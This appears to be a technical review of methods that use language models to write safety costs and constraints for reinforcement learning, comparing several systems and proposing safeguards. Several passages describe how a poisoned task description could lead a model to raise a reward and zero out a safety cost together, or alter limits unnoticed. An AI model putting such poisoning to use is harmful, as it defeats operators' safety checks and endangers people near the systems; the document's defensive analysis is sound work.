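The traffic rule "keep left unless overtaking" is four words in English, but writing it as a cost function requires code that recognises overtaking, and the code has to change when the car enters a country with different rules. Wang, Fang and colleagues argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that writing and maintaining such costs by hand soon becomes unworkable. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *From Text to Trajectory* that hand-written costs often don't transfer to new tasks. Most also cover a single state, such as touching lava, whereas many real rules depend on what happened earlier, such as not driving after drinking wine. A cost for hitting people can serve many tasks, as Ray and colleagues argued, but costs for rules like those on driving need rewriting more often.

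Both groups built systems that use the text of a rule to check for violations. In SMALL, Wang and colleagues' system, one language model condenses the rule and another checks whether each robot's situation breaks it. In a task with two four-legged robots, SMALL reduced the average cost of violations from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. The operator still sets the cost limit in SMALL, but in Dong and colleagues' formulation the limit depends on the text too, so whoever writes the rule also controls how often the agent may break it.

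### E2CFD: costs that become part of the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, presented what they believed was the first use of a language model to design cost functions for safe reinforcement learning. Their system works in rounds:

1. The language model reads the task description, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code, and writes several cost functions. Engineers add some rough ones of their own.
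2. A program discards code with syntax errors, and a person rejects functions that clearly contradict the safety requirement.
3. The system trains a policy with each cost function for a limited time and scores the result. A language model writes the scoring function too.
4. The scores become weights. If two functions have normalised scores of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined cost is three quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second. The language model receives the best combination so far and writes new functions.

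In the test task, the Point robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. Plain PPO reached the goal in every episode but entered hazards 22 times per 100 episodes. Four versions of E2CFD, with different scoring functions and training times before scoring, reduced this rate to between 0 and 3.9 per 100 episodes. Three of them reached the goal in every episode, and the fourth did so in 86.7% of episodes. The version with no hazard entries took about 1.6 times as long to train as PPO. The hazards never moved, so a cost function that suited this layout might fail in another.

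E2CFD adds the generated cost directly to the reward and enforces no limit d. A generated cost that rewards the robot for visiting some place would therefore act as a second reward. The main defence against this is the person who reviews the functions in step 2.

### RL2: penalties for a power network

*RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write penalties for a controller that runs a local power network. Every 15 minutes, the controller adjusts generators, solar inverters and batteries. The operator writes the reward, the negative of the running cost. The voltage at each point in the network must stay within 5% of its nominal value, and the power through each line must stay below the line's capacity. The operator states these limits in the prompt, and the model, qwen-max, writes two penalty functions and chooses their weights. Equipment limits, such as a generator's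 maximum output, are built into the range of actions, so the penalty code cannot change them.

Before training, the system checks that the code runs and that the penalties grow as violations get worse. After training, it tests the controller on one typical day and labels the penalties "good" or "bad" according to the number of violations. The model then revises them. Yang and colleagues ran this process five times on each of two standard test networks, with 33 and 69 connection points:

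| Network | Penalties | Voltage readings outside the limits | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points | First version | 8.5% | 15.04 |
| 33 points | Final version | 0.14% | 15.12 |
| 69 points | First version | 4.5% | 25.73 |
| 69 points | Final version | 0.11% | 30.38 |

On the smaller network, 0.14% is about four of the day's 3,168 readings. The revisions barely raised the running cost there but raised it by 18% on the larger network. A conventional optimisation program with a full model of the network did better on both measures, with no violations and running costs of 11.83 and 24.11. These final figures come from the same typical day that guided the revisions, so the controller may do worse on other days.

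The check before training would catch a penalty that shrinks as violations get worse, but not one with a weight close to zero. It would also miss a change in the prompt's upper voltage limit from 1.05 to 1.10. The violation count on the test day would reveal both problems if the operator calculates it from the original limits.

### PROCO: a cost checked against data

PROCO, which Xue, Yuan and colleagues describe in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (May 2026), checks the generated cost more thoroughly. It trains a policy entirely from recordings. Recordings of real machines contain few accidents, because somebody usually intervenes first, so a learning algorithm has little evidence of what is dangerous. PROCO has a language model write the missing cost function from a description of the danger, with instructions to be cautious and flag states that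 are merely close to danger.

A program then tests whether the function flags all of 100 recorded unsafe states and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If the function fails, the model receives the result and tries again, with up to ten queries in all. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must keep at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first function written by OpenAI's o4-mini flagged anything within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, but this included only 2% of the safe states. The second version used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. PROCO accepted the third version, which used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

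PROCO also trains neural networks to predict how the robot will move, and uses them to simulate accidents that start from recorded states. It learns from these simulations which states look safe but inevitably lead to harm, for example because the robot is moving too fast to stop. The cost limit is zero.

They added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with no unsafe states in the training data:

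| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Reward without PROCO | Reward with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gain in safety is large, but the average reward fell by at least half. Xue and colleagues counted a task as safe if its scaled cost was at most 1, which appears to mean an average cost of up to 10 per episode, so a "safe" task can still include violations.

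The checks contributed a lot to the result. When the researchers used the model's first attempt without revision, FISOR with PROCO was safe on 8 of the 17 tasks instead of 15. But if no function passes within ten queries, PROCO uses the best one anyway. An operator worried about tampering should stop at that point and have a person look at the text.

### VLM-Safe-RL: an early warning from camera images

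A collision cost reaches the training algorithm only after a crash. VLM-Safe-RL, which Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, published in June 2026, keeps the simulator's collision cost and a limit of 25, but adds a warning from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP compares each camera frame with four descriptions of danger, such as a racing car about to hit a barrier. The resulting danger score lies between 0 and 1, and its average over a training round, c̄, enters the multiplier update:

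λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035(J_C − 25) + 0.01(c̄ − 0.5))

CLIP also compares the frame with four descriptions of good driving, and a close match adds a bonus to the reward. A confidence weight reduces both signals when a frame is ambiguous to CLIP.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on traffic that the policy had not trained on. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit.

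| MetaDrive level | Catastrophes, ordinary multiplier | Catastrophes, VLM-Safe-RL | Over the limit, ordinary multiplier | Over the limit, VLM-Safe-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 43% | 38% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 51% | 35% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 36% | 39% |

Only the fall in catastrophes on Medium was statistically reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 26 percentage points. Tetteh and Fleming attribute it to merging traffic, which is visible several steps before a collision. On Easy, the camera rarely shows the danger before impact. On Hard, the multiplier's final value ranged from 0.10 to 0.93 across training runs. Starting the multiplier at 0.5 reduced catastrophes on Hard to 25%, but this could be due to chance. In a separate racing task, replacing CLIP with the much larger Qwen2-VL-7B cut the return from 48.4 to 8.2 without making the car safer.

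The early warning itself may account for little of the improvement. In the formula as published, the warning changes the multiplier by at most 0.005 per round, as much as a cost 0.14 over the limit would. In the racing task, adding the warning reduced the average cost only from 40.7 to 40.2. Adding the confidence weight reduced the cost to 22.5, but it also halved the return, from 63.8 to 31.8, because it reduces the reward bonus too. The weaker bonus may explain much of the drop in cost.

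### Language models that design the whole decision problem

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) presents ARPG, a framework in which the language model designs everything except the robot and the training algorithm. A series of GPT-5.2 agents reads a task description and a file that describes the robot, then writes, in order, the task's parameters, the objective, the variables, the constraints, and finally the states, actions and reward. Other agents turn this design into simulator code.

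The constraint agent may write any condition that restricts the robot's actions or its movement from one state to another. For a humanoid that had to walk forward without falling, the constraints included motor limits, consistency checks on the robot's orientation and foot contacts, and rules that end a run after a fall or when time runs out. These conditions become bounds on the actions, rules for ending a run, and penalties in the reward. ARPG's design process does not set up a separate cost with a limit d.

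Out of ten attempts per task, ARPG produced a successful policy all ten times for balancing a pole, nine times each for a walking "ant" and an arm reaching for a target, and four times each for the humanoid and an arm lifting an object. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code succeeded at most once on the humanoid and never on lifting. These success counts don't measure whether the policies were safe.

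ARPG failed every attempt at reaching and lifting when its agents wrote their parts in parallel instead of in a fixed order. But the fixed order lets an early error spread. If a poisoned description gives the wrong height threshold for a fall, that number can end up in both the rule for ending a run and the penalty for falling. A correction agent checks a part only if the agent that wrote it reports low confidence. Experts can inspect and edit every intermediate result, but Je-Gal and colleagues did not do so in their tests.

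### Why shared authorship matters

| System | Who writes the cost | Who sets the limit | Could one poisoned text change both reward and cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2CFD | Language model, with some drafts by engineers | Nobody; the cost is added to the reward | Yes, in effect, because the generated cost is part of the training reward |
| RL2 | Language model | Operator sets the voltage and power limits; nobody limits total cost | Yes, in effect, though the operator's own part of the reward stays the same |
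| PROCO | Language model, with automatic checks | Researchers, at zero | No; the reward comes from the recordings |
| VLM-Safe-RL | Simulator's designers; CLIP adds a warning | Researchers, at 25 | It could change the reward bonus and the warning, but not the collision cost |
| ARPG | Language-model agents | Language-model agents; nobody limits total cost | Yes |

PROCO would lose its advantage if an operator combined it with a system like Eureka and gave both the same task description.

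A fixed constraint protects against a bad reward because the feasible set does not depend on the reward. Let x be the text that the language model reads. If the model writes both functions from x, the problem becomes

maximise J_R(π; x) subject to J_C(π; x) ≤ d

and a change to x can change the feasible set along with the reward. Suppose somebody adds a false note to the warehouse cart's task description that the packing area is always empty. The model might raise the reward for route B to 20 and also set the cost of near misses there to 0. The cart then takes route B every time and causes ten near misses per trip, compared with an average of two under the fixed cost.

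Unintentional errors in the reward and the cost can coincide in the same way. A model that mistakes centimetres for metres when it writes the reward may well do the same when it writes the cost. Suppose 5% of generated rewards encourage something harmful, and 5% of cost functions fail to count that harm. If the errors are independent, they occur together in 0.25% of cases. If one misunderstanding causes both, they could occur together in as many as 5%.

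A corrupted constraint can also be worse than none. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical representation of the rule with random numbers in the SMALL experiments, the average cost of violations rose from 5.8 to 34.5, compared with 22.4 for robots trained without a learned cost. The result shows how much the system depends on receiving the right rule, although the random numbers were not an attack.

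### Reviewing a generated cost and then freezing it

An operator can still use a language model to draft the cost. If a person reviews the draft and then removes the model's write access before training, the generated cost is as fixed as a hand-written one. PROCO comes close to this arrangement. Its cost function stays the same once policy training begins, but a program does the review instead of a person. PROCO's improvement from 8 safe tasks to 15 supports testing and revising the cost before training, but it does not show how well such a review would detect deliberate tampering.

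Reading the code is not enough to catch errors in a cost function. In another PROCO task, a walking robot had to stay below a speed limit, and o4-mini wrote a function that flagged any speed above 95% of it. A reviewer would probably have approved this function, since it was stricter than the description required. But it missed 2 of the 100 unsafe states, because the robot's sensors measure its speed at the end of each step, and it may have moved faster earlier in the step. The model had to widen the margin from 5% to 15%.

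Testing against recordings has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the harms that were recorded. If every recorded near miss happened in the packing area, a cost function that ignores the public footpath would pass. A reviewer who knows the building might notice the omission, especially if they work from the site's safety rules rather than the text given to the model.

The operator also has to review the finished cost. In E2CFD, a person checks the individual functions before the system assigns them weights and combines them, so a sound function can pass review and then receive a weight close to zero.

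### Letting the model only tighten the limit

Another option is to keep the hand-written cost c and limit d, and let the model add a second cost c_x that is never negative. The combined cost is then at least as large as the original for every policy:

J_c(π) ≤ J_{c + c_x}(π) ≤ d

Any policy that meets the limit on the combined cost also meets the original limit. A poisoned text can therefore only remove policies from the feasible set. To guarantee this, the operator's program must replace negative values of c_x with 0 and reject any increase in d.

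VLM-Safe-RL does not quite meet this condition, because a danger score below 0.5 lowers the multiplier. If the multiplier settles at a positive value, the two terms in the published formula must cancel, so

J_C = 25 − (0.01/0.035)(c̄ − 0.5)

If CLIP never detected any danger, the cost would settle at about 25.14 instead of 25. The effect is tiny, and replacing c̄ − 0.5 with max(0, c̄ − 0.5) would remove it.

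Tetteh and Fleming also tested a design closer to tighten-only, in which the danger score is added to the simulator's cost. On the hardest racing track, CPO had catastrophes in 20% of episodes with this addition and 13% without CLIP. The inequality above holds only if training meets the limit, and an added cost can make that impossible. The limit was 25, and a danger score averaging 0.6 would add 600 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode unless the researchers scaled it down heavily. Giving the generated cost its own limit and multiplier would avoid this problem, but Tetteh and Fleming leave that design for later work.

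Tightening the constraint can also cause harm that goes unmeasured. Suppose a poisoned text leads the model to add a cost of 10 to every trip by the cart's safe route A. With a limit of d = 2, the cart can now use route A on only 20% of its trips. Even with an uncorrupted reward, the best choice for the other 80% is route C, which crosses the footpath where no camera records near misses. The cart then causes an average of 6.4 near misses with pedestrians per trip, up from zero. To catch this, the operator can take a policy trained on a trusted reward, measure its cost with each proposed addition, and reject any addition that puts the policy over the limit.
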